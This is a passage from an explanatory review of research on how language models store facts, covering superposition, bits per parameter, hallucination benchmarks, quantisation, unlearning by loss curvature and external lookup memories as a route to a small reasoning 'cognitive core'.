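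*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a small model to connect this geometry to performance. When superposition is strong, the loss depends mainly on a weighted sum of squared overlaps, so it is proportional to 1/d, where d is the model's width. At most about d²/2 features can have overlaps this small.

The information bottleneck compresses by discarding irrelevant details, whereas compression through superposition makes even useful features interfere with one another. Narrowing a representation may therefore only add errors to the features that the network already uses, without pushing it towards a simpler rule.

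### Language models during training

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied the information bottleneck to language models. X was the current token, in some tests along with up to three tokens before it, and Y was the same number of tokens after it. To get finite values, they compared the direction of each representation T with 100 random directions and recorded how close it was to each. This is a softer version of binning, so their figures are useful for comparing models but are not the true amounts of information. They measured compression as I(T;Y)/I(X;T). A ratio of 1 means that every bit the model keeps about the input is also informative about the text that follows.

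They used OLMo 2 checkpoints saved at intervals during pretraining. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the following text rose first. As the training loss began to level off, information about the current token fell and the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar course. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase, but its ratio then drifted slowly away from 1.

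The smallest model did not compress the most, which is evidence against a shortage of memory as the cause of this compression. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model has to be large enough for its data before it can compress well. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on about 7% as much text, did compress.

They then compared 47 models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks.

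| Measure | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of the two | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.52 means the ratio accounts for about 27% of the variation in the models' rankings. The ratio predicted scores on mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge but not on following instructions, where the correlation was 0.07. The best predictor, preference information, measures what the representations keep rather than how compressed they are. Models from different developers differ in training data and methods, which could affect both compression and performance.

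Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured compression by effective rank, the number of directions that a set of representations in effect uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along direction i. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

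In OLMo and Pythia models, this number fell sharply at the start of training, then rose to two or three times its low point, and later fell again. During the rise, the probabilities Pythia models gave to answers became more like those from looking up short phrases in the training text. The resemblance then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, improved mostly during the final fall, so representations can become more compressed while a model gets better at recalling facts.

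The two groups' measures don't always agree. Li and colleagues report a late compression phase in Pythia models of every size they tracked, but by Conklin's measure the 6.9-billion-parameter model's representations were still expanding late in training.

A fall in effective rank can also be a sign of damage. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that when a language model was trained further on numerical time series, its effective rank on ordinary text dropped from about 165 to 25 and its predictions of that text got worse. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also lowered a model's effective rank. The model then solved more competition problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256, probably because its answers had become less varied.

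### Compression in the middle layers

Researchers also measure how compression changes from layer to layer as a trained model processes text. In many language models, the middle layers seem to use far fewer directions than the layers before and after them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces this dip to the token that marks the start of the text. In the middle layers, that token's representation can become thousands of times longer than those of other tokens.

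Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the marker's representation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. Because the measure uses squared lengths, the marker's direction accounts for at least 99.99% of the total, so the effective rank is close to 1 whatever the other 99 representations contain. Low effective rank in these layers is therefore weak evidence that the model has discarded details about the words.

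Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this explanation in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. When they removed one layer's contribution to the marker's representation, the entropy measure stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dipping to 0.02.

The usefulness of the middle layers depends on the task. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer's representations, the classifiers worked best on the middle half of the network, but next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations separate meanings most cleanly once entropy has begun to rise again after its dip. The most compressed layer is therefore not always the best, even for tasks that depend on meaning.

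### Does changing compression change generalisation?

Encoding new text in fewer bits is the same as predicting it better, so it can't explain better prediction. Encoding the training text in fewer bits doesn't guarantee better prediction of new text, because a model can do it by memorising. *Know Your Limits* (2025) proves that generalisation gets worse when training pushes a model's loss below the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of its training text.

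Hinton and van Camp's peptide experiment is a fairly direct test of whether limiting the information in a network's weights improves generalisation, because they added a penalty on that information but kept the network and data the same. Error fell by a large amount, which is good evidence that such a penalty can help when examples are scarce, although the result comes from one small data set.

The evidence that compressed representations explain generalisation is less favourable. Goldfeld and colleagues trained the small tanh network with and without a regulariser that kept its weights from pushing the outputs towards −1 and 1. The regulariser almost eliminated compression, yet the network classified 98% of new cases correctly, compared with 97% without it. The unregularised network's loss on new cases also began to rise late in training, while two of its layers were still compressing.

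Chelombiev and colleagues instead used weight decay, which increased compression and also prevented overfitting. Both regularisers helped, although one reduced compression and the other increased it, so compression was probably not the main reason for the benefit. Neither experiment settles the matter, because each regulariser also changes other properties of the weights.

Li and colleagues compressed language models' internal representations after training by keeping only the ten directions with the most variation. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, this reduced accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they instead removed those ten directions and kept all the others, accuracy was 96.6%. The small variations that compression would discard first were evidently essential, though a model trained with fewer directions from the start might have arranged its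 information differently. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

A better test would vary compression during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a training penalty to encourage compression in classifiers that make decisions through human-readable concepts. Researchers could test the idea in language models by training otherwise identical models with different penalty strengths, then comparing them on unfamiliar rules and on random facts, which none of these language-model studies did.

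## Whether more memory in the weights means fewer false answers

A network can drop details that a rule makes unnecessary, but it has to store every digit of a random phone number. Extra weights should therefore help a model recall random facts, whether or not they help it learn rules. Whether the model then makes fewer false statements also depends on how it responds when it lacks the answer.

### Two bits per weight

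Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a weight can hold. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Apart from the name, one person's details take 47.6 bits to record, including one bit for the pronoun. They used a program to turn the records into short biographies, then trained small language models only on these.

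The amount a model had stored was calculated from its loss on only the words that stated the facts. If a person's details take 47.6 bits to encode, and a trained model needs only 7.6 more bits, it must have stored the other 40.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The networks' depth and width made little difference. (Morris and colleagues got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits, with random strings.)

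At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 16 billion bits, enough for about 690 million phone numbers at 23.25 bits each, not counting the names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a 7-billion-parameter model, with 14 billion bits, could hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Both figures extrapolate the measured rate to models at least 14 times larger than any in the experiment.

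### Why models miss facts they have room for

Many facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in a model's training text. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model holds about 340 million phone numbers.

Other training text can also reduce how much useful knowledge the weights store. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. The models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would store only about 17 million phone numbers.

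Much of that loss was avoidable. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful text, without any explanation of what it meant, the models stored half as much as they had without junk, instead of a twentieth. The weights evidently had room for many more useful facts than the models stored when trained on unmarked text. This gives some support to Karpathy's view that poor internet text takes up much of a model's capacity.

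A model may also store a fact in a form it can't use. Earlier work by the same researchers found that when a person's biography always had the same wording, a model could learn to recite it but could answer almost no questions about that person. Varying the wording solved the problem without reducing how much the models could store.

A model can therefore get a fairly common fact wrong even when it has plenty of capacity. The lower bounds on false answers still apply, because they depend on the memory budget for those facts, not on the model's capacity.

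### Size and frequency in larger experiments

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models of increasing size on facts from a knowledge graph, a database of relations between things. They counted only hallucinations for which the correct answer appeared word for word in the training data. Larger models and longer training reduced these errors, but reducing hallucinations to 5% of the training data took a model about ten times the size given by the usual scaling recipe. A developer who follows that recipe should expect a model that predicts text efficiently but misstates many facts in its training data.

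Later studies looked for the same pattern in models trained on ordinary text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated service compared the resulting 8,913 references with scholarly databases. Each reference got a score from 0 to 1 for how well its title, authors, year and other details matched a real work, and this score was multiplied by another for relevance.

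For 16 models with known sizes, from four families, the average score on a topic roughly followed

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often it appears in training text. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives these scores:

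| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

By this formula, giving a model ten times as many parameters helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

The formula is based on the idea that superposition makes facts interfere with one another, so recalling a fact means detecting a signal in noise. The signal strengthens as the fact appears more often in training, and the noise weakens as the network grows. If both follow power laws, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is a weighted sum of log frequency and log size, like the sum inside the formula. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it keeps the score between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that the data don't rule out other curves.

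The references fit the idea that larger models recall rarer facts. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, fabricated most of its references. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same 1971 book with different publication years. Models of all sizes sometimes recalled a real paper but got some of its details wrong, as one would expect of a system that stores a little about many facts.

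Size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in scores, and size and topic frequency together account for 60%. Scores for models with the same number of parameters but different training differed by as much as 0.23. The study covers only one kind of fact, in English, with one prompt, and Smith and colleagues couldn't see or vary the models' training text. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. His co-authors compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers, excluding his own ratings, and found 94% agreement and no case in which the service accepted a fabricated reference.

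Adding parameters may be an inefficient way to fix errors about rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. They recommend looking such facts up instead.

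*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) found an even closer relationship between model size and accuracy. Its test has 1,400 questions that a model shouldn't be able to answer by reasoning, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. But Li discarded any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, so part of this relationship comes from how the questions were selected.

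Newer models did no better on Li's questions than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual recall had improved as fast as other abilities. On broader tests, however, small models have been catching up with large ones. Willison (2026) reports that in August the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 came within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on a general index of ability.

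A model's recall of facts seems to depend more on how many weights it has in total than on how many it uses at any one moment. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights. Li found that the total number of weights predicted such models' recall better than the number active for each token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, mixture-of-experts models that used only 8.8% of their weights at a time still stored about three-quarters as much knowledge as ordinary models of the same total size.

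### Knowing more and guessing less

None of these results shows that larger models are better at declining to answer. Smith and colleagues asked for ten references and no commentary, so a model had little chance to decline, and Li's scoring did not penalise wrong answers.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures recall and guessing separately. The benchmark, run by the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without a search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers falsely, instead of declining or giving a partly correct answer. A model that gets 40 questions out of 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has an accuracy of 40% and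 a hallucination rate of 50%.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy correlated strongly with model size but the hallucination rate did not.

Results from 2026 show that the two measures can move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested MiniCPM5-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and two versions of Kimi, K2.6 and K3. It reports that K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, while *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives 2.8 trillion for K3. The last two columns are calculated from the two measures that Artificial Analysis reports, ignoring partly correct answers.

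| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers, as a share of all questions | Correct answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33% | 39% | 26% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 46% | 51% | 28% | 63% |

Kimi K3 answered many more questions correctly than K2.6, but it was also more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. These changes roughly cancelled out, so it gave false answers to about the same share of all questions. A user could still trust K3's answers more, because a larger share of them were correct. A comparison of three models can't separate the effect of size from that of training, but it shows that a larger model's answers can be more reliable even if it doesn't give fewer false ones overall.

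The lowest hallucination rates come from very different models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, in first place at 1%. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given the same model a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of −1. These figures imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. It avoided false answers by declining to answer almost every question, like Kalai and colleagues' small model that knows no Māori.

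A model that knows a lot can also have a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the newer edition of the benchmark, leaves out questions that had become too easy. In this edition, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave satisfactory answers to 38.8% of the questions. But Llama gave false answers to 30% and Gemma to 59%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma only about 3%. Neither size nor knowledge explains that difference, so their training probably does.

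Abstentions can contain falsehoods too. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist. It reports that 11 of 64 sampled answers that correctly declined still made false claims about related concepts. A benchmark that counts such answers as abstentions will underestimate hallucination.

Larger models may also make errors that are harder to catch. Hron and colleagues trained separate detectors to spot hallucinations. The detectors did worse on the output of larger models, although larger detectors did better on the output of any given model.

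### Shrinking a trained model

Developers often shrink a model after training so that it runs on cheaper hardware. One way is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 16-bit weights and then quantised them. Quantising to 8 bits had almost no effect on how much knowledge the models stored, even when they were at full capacity. Quantising to 4 bits reduced their capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold about 240 million phone numbers instead of 690 million.

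If these figures hold for larger models, 4-bit weights are a poor way to store facts in a fixed amount of disk space. Sixteen billion 4-bit weights take up as much space as 8 billion 8-bit weights, but they would hold 11 billion bits of knowledge rather than 16 billion. The experiment used one quantisation method on models packed with random facts, and a model with spare capacity might lose less. It also didn't test reasoning.

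Pruning, which removes weights altogether, seems to damage factual recall before other abilities. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin et al., 2023) found that removing more than 30% of a model's weights clearly reduced its recall of facts from training. Models could lose 60% to 70% of their weights and still largely keep their ability to use information in the prompt, including the ability to learn a simple rule from a few examples. This fits the view that rules take less memory than facts, although the models tested are now several generations old.

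### Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

If a trained model lacks a fact but has room for it, a developer can try to add the fact by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set. Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about whether this increases hallucination.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied the share whose answers it didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar answers slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions it could previously answer. This may be because training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up.

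Li, Consul and colleagues (2024), in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They worked at Lamini, a company with its own method for fine-tuning models on facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Mistral models on questions from two standard tests, paired once with the true answers and once with random 32-character strings. After about 100 passes through the data, the Llama model's training loss was close to zero in both cases. It could reproduce the random strings, and its answers to unrelated questions were mostly unchanged.

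Lamini's main result concerns the facts that the models were trained on, while Gekhman and colleagues looked for damage to facts that the model already knew. Adding new facts could therefore make a model accurate about those facts but less accurate about others. Lamini did check for side effects, but the published evidence is mostly a few sample answers and a statement that scores on a general test hardly changed. In one of those samples, the model trained on random strings claimed that men have more ribs than women and cited a study that seems not to exist. The original model had also got that question wrong, so the additional training had not corrected the error.

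A hundred passes also take about a hundred times as much computation as one. To reduce the computation, Li and colleagues at Lamini add a large set of small networks, called memory experts, to a model whose original weights stay fixed. For each question, the system selects a few experts, such as 32 out of a million, and trains only those until they reproduce the answer.

They claim that 2 billion added weights could store at least a billion facts exactly. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per weight, that leaves 4 bits per fact, barely enough for one decimal digit. The same weights could hold about 170 million phone numbers, or about 24 million random strings like those in Lamini's experiment, assuming each character is a capital letter or a digit.

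## Whether facts can be separated from reasoning

Lamini's memory experts hold new facts in weights added beside the original network. A more ambitious design would move nearly all facts out of the network and into an external store. A small memory in the weights would then not necessarily lead to more false answers, because the external store would provide extra room for facts. But this helps only if the network can still reason without those facts, as Karpathy assumes in his proposal for a cognitive core. Some researchers have tested this by deleting memorised material from a trained model, and others by training models to keep facts outside the network from the start.

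### Deleting what a model has memorised

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for weights that only a few texts depend on. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Their measure is loss curvature, which is how sharply a model's loss rises when someone nudges its weights in a particular direction. (A direction here means a fixed combination of changes to many weights.)

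If a model has memorised a passage, a small change to the relevant weights spoils the recitation, so curvature on that passage is high. When curvature is averaged over many passages, however, a low value is a sign of memorised material. Suppose one direction matters only for reciting a single passage, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on 999 others. Its average is 0.1. A direction used for grammar might have a curvature of only 1, but on all 1,000 passages, so its average is 1.

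The edit treats each weight matrix W in four steps.

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. Record the signals a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output, which measure how the loss responds to small changes there.
2. Compute A, the average of aaᵀ, and G, the average of ggᵀ. Together they give an estimate of curvature known as K-FAC. An exact calculation would need a number for every pair of weights.
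3. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A and uᵢ of G, which are the independent directions in which the signals and gradients vary, and their eigenvalues μⱼ and λᵢ. Each pair uᵢvⱼᵀ is a direction in the weight matrix, with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ.
4. Write W as the sum of all the terms Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Keep the terms with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

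Merullo and colleagues edited three of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They chose the layers and the 60% threshold using passages the model was known to have memorised, but the edit itself doesn't use a list of things to forget.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
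| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

One of the logic tests used an invented language whose rules were in the prompt, so memorised answers could not have helped much. On the factual tests, accuracy fell most for the rarest kinds of facts. It fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies, but changed by a few points at most on the largest cities of countries.

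The same edit improved generalisation in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with 10% of its labels deliberately wrong. Losing the memorised labels did no harm because they were false. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images instead of 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The language-model results separate logic very well from recitation but much less well from facts. The edited model kept roughly three-quarters or more of its factual accuracy, so its logic scores don't show that a model can reason without facts. The edit doesn't make the network smaller, and it made ordinary text harder to predict by about a quarter of a bit per token. The method measures how widely the model uses a direction, so a rule that few texts need could look the same as a memorised passage.

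Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* connects the results to the cognitive core, while Merullo and colleagues suggest only that the results might point to smaller models specialised for reasoning. They also expect some of the suppressed text to return after further training, as happens when developers try to make a model unlearn a subject.

### Training a model to look facts up

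A network that never stores the facts avoids that problem. *KARLA* (2026) cites theoretical work by Houliston and colleagues suggesting that looking facts up works better than memorising them when capacity is limited. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues built networks of this kind in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). Later papers call them limited-memory language models.

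They first had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learned from these examples and marked up a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. This gave a database of 54.6 million facts, each in the form of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. In the training text, a lookup now came before each such value. The network then trained on next-token prediction as usual, except that the values did not count:

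loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), summed over all tokens except the looked-up values

An ordinary model that stores Alice's phone number reduces its loss by up to 23.25 bits each time the number appears. Under this loss, storing the number gives no reduction, but the model can still reduce its loss by looking the number up at the right moment and using it well in the text that follows. When the trained model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the context window.

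Zhao and colleagues compared two identical networks of 382 million parameters trained on the same text, one with database lookups and one without. They measured the share of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supported. Lookups raised this share from 14.0% to 31.9%, close to the 34.0% of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When the database was disconnected, the share for the network trained with lookups fell to 12.8%. Models with and without lookups did about equally well on five tests of language understanding.

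On a test of completing factual statements, the gain was smaller, from 52.0% to 58.1%. The limited-memory model still completed 38.5% of them correctly without its database. It may have guessed some from the wording, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some facts remained in the weights.

*Co-LMLM* (Yair Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces queries phrased in words with the model's internal state at the point where it needs a fact. Training pulls this state towards the model's representation of a question with the same answer, and pushes it away from its representations of other questions. Facts no longer have to fit the form of entity, relation and value, so the method also works on general web text. The largest store had about 2.2 billion entries.

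They report that a network with 360 million parameters scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified. At 2 bits per weight, such a network could store only about a third of a bit for each of those 2.2 billion entries, so the external memory clearly matters. But questions that ask for a single fact mostly test the store and the search rather than reasoning.

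### Lookup tables inside the network

Memory layers move facts a shorter distance. A memory layer is a large table of trained keys and values that takes the place of one of the network's ordinary computing layers. The table is still parametric memory, because training sets its contents, but each token uses only a few of its entries. The layer compares a query q with the keys kᵢ, picks the closest ones and returns a weighted average of their values vᵢ:

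output = Σ sᵢvᵢ, where s = softmax(kᵢ · q) over the chosen entries

Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by building each key from two halves. With 1,024 options for each half, there are about a million keys, but the layer can find the best ones with only 2,048 comparisons.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, added such tables to networks of up to 8 billion parameters. A 1.3-billion-parameter network scored 32.6 on TriviaQA without a table and 62.1 with the largest one, which brought the total to about 139 billion parameters. Llama 2 scored slightly higher, at 64.0, with only 7 billion parameters but ten times as much training compute. The table therefore reduced the computation needed but required far more storage, about twenty times Llama's parameters. Memory layers also couldn't replace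 the rest of the network, as results improved when up to three computing layers were swapped for memory layers, then got worse with more.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler table called Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. Hash functions turn the last two or three tokens into positions in the table. A gate between 0 and 1 then scales the retrieved values by how well they fit the context, which helps when unrelated phrases share a position.

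Cheng and colleagues think using a table reduces the work a network has to do. An ordinary language model they cite took about six layers to get from "Wales" as a country to Diana, Princess of Wales, as a person. A table can supply a fixed phrase like that almost at once, freeing later layers for harder problems. They found that the representations in layer 5 of their network most resembled those in about layer 12 of a comparable network without a table.

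They also asked how to divide a fixed number of parameters between lookup and computation. Starting from a mixture-of-experts model, they moved some of the inactive parameters from the experts to the table, keeping the total number of parameters and the number active per token constant. Prediction loss followed a U-shaped curve as the table's share grew. The best split gave the table 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters, both at 5.7 billion parameters in total and at 9.9 billion. Even with about 60% in the table, the model did about as well as one with no table. But the gain at the best split was small. At 9.9 billion parameters, loss fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109, or about 0.02 bits per token.

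The three designs use different stores and different baselines:

| | Limited-memory model | Memory layers | Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 382 million parameters | 8 billion | 21 billion |
| Store | 54.6 million facts | 64 billion parameters | 5.7 billion parameters |
| Baseline | Same network, no lookups | Same network, no table | Mixture of experts with the same total |
| Facts | Supported claims: 14.0% → 31.9% | TriviaQA: 63.6 → 68.2 | TriviaQA: 48.8 → 50.7 |
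| Reasoning and code | Language understanding: about equal | Two programming tests: 29.9 → 31.7 and 44.2 → 42.2 | Difficult reasoning problems: 50.9 → 55.9; competition mathematics: 28.3 → 30.7 |

(Berges and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues scored TriviaQA differently, so their scores can't be compared directly.)

Berges and colleagues added parameters, so their gain on facts could come simply from more memory. Engram had no extra parameters, and it improved reasoning more than factual recall. On PopQA, another test of facts, it gained only 0.2 points. This suggests that lookup helps reasoning, but not that the table stores facts better than the experts did.

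Cheng and colleagues switched the table off after training and found that the model relied on it much more for facts than for reading. The model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests and 81% to 93% on reading tests, where the answer is in the text. They report no such figures for reasoning, because a network trained with a table may fail without it for reasons unrelated to where its knowledge is stored.

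### When the lookup goes wrong

A system can give a false answer even when its external memory contains the right fact, because the search may find the wrong entry or the network may misuse the right one. If the search finds the right entry 90% of the time and the network then uses it correctly 95% of the time, the system uses the right fact correctly in only about 86% of answers.

Zhao and colleagues looked for search errors by comparing their models' actual lookups with perfect ones. The models predicted text better with perfect lookups, so some errors came from badly written queries or wrong matches. They also tested the more common approach, retrieval-augmented generation, which puts whole documents in the context window. When they gave a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model the four most relevant Wikipedia articles, its accuracy at completing factual statements rose from 28.4% to 75.8%,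 but the share of supported claims in its biographies rose only from 15.2% to 20.1%.

So about a quarter of the statements were still wrong, and four-fifths of the biographical claims were wrong or possibly wrong. The figures don't show how often the search failed and how often the model misread a good article. Zhao and colleagues observed that small models often used the articles poorly and were distracted by irrelevant text. GPT-2 is very old, and O'Brien and colleagues' much larger filtered models answered well when given a passage about a subject they had never been trained on.

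Larger stores are harder to search. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own design, which picks one fact per question and is more likely to pick a wrong one when there are more entries. Suppose each wrong entry independently has a one in a million chance of looking like a better match than the right one. The search would then fail about 10% of the time with 100,000 entries and about 63% of the time with a million.

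A search can also reject weak matches and return nothing, which would give a model a good reason to abstain. Zhao and colleagues rejected matches below a similarity of 0.6. But a strict threshold discards some correct entries and a loose one accepts the birthdays of people with similar names, which is the same trade-off as in membership testing.

### What reasoning needs

Goedecke's doubt about the cognitive core was that people learn to reason from particular examples and may need to keep them. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence that reasoning draws on stored material. Its method looks up worked procedures instead of facts. The procedures improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results in competition mathematics and programming, even though the model had probably trained on similar material. On programming and difficult science questions, they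 did no better than letting the model reason for longer. At least some of the material used in reasoning can therefore be stored outside the weights, but the model still needs access to it.

Facts are harder to separate from reasoning in arithmetic. In a word problem about sheep in three cities, Merullo and colleagues' edited model followed the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same benchmark hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorised many sums or calculates them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Goodfire points out that people also rely on memorised multiplication tables. This is a weaker objection than Goedecke's because a core could use a calculator, but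 it shows that deleting rarely used directions can remove a useful skill along with the trivia.

Their example of improved logic should be read with caution. The original model answered that "False or not (True) and False" is true, while the edited model correctly answered that it is false. But the edited model's working groups the terms wrongly and evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, and these two mistakes happen to produce the right answer.

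Another objection is that a system needs some knowledge of its own to look up the right item. Picking one entry out of 54.6 million takes about 26 bits of information. A question such as "When was Napoleon born?" supplies them because it specifies the person and the fact. A question about why a cup cracked doesn't specify which property of porcelain to look up, so the network has to supply that part of the query from its own knowledge.

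*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that small reasoning models run into gaps in their knowledge more often than larger ones and benefit less from help. This is a problem for a small core, which would need help most. The paper proposes training a small model to reason first and to query an external model when it reaches a gap. The external model sees only the query, so the small model must itself identify what is missing.

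Some systems avoid part of the difficulty by not letting the model decide when to look up a fact. *Evolve* (2026) sends every factual question to its store, because its developers consider small models' estimates of their own knowledge unreliable. Engram does a lookup at every token. Neither approach helps a model identify when a problem depends on a fact that the question doesn't mention.

### A test of the cognitive core

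A decisive experiment would train pairs of networks on the same text with the same training compute, at several sizes up to at least the billion parameters Karpathy suggested. One network in each pair would learn facts in the usual way. The other would train with the facts left out of its loss and would look them up. Afterwards, every network would have access to the same store, and researchers would compare them on

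- problems with unfamiliar rules, where the prompt supplies every fact needed
- problems that need several facts the question doesn't name
- questions whose answers are missing from the store, where the right response is to abstain.

If Karpathy's proposal is right, the networks trained without facts should reason at least as well as their partners, and one with a billion parameters should come close to a far larger network using the same store. If the larger network stayed well ahead even with every fact in the prompt, its extra weights must do more than store facts.

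Zhao's and Yair Feldman's teams come closest to this design, because they trained matched networks with and without lookups. But their networks had at most 382 million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues describe complex reasoning as an open challenge for such models. Merullo and colleagues edited a network that had already been trained with its facts in place, and Engram's network and table were trained together. *OCC-RAG* (2026) presents an "Optimal Cognitive Core" for question answering, a narrower goal than Karpathy's general problem-solver.

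## Whether more computation at answer time reduces errors

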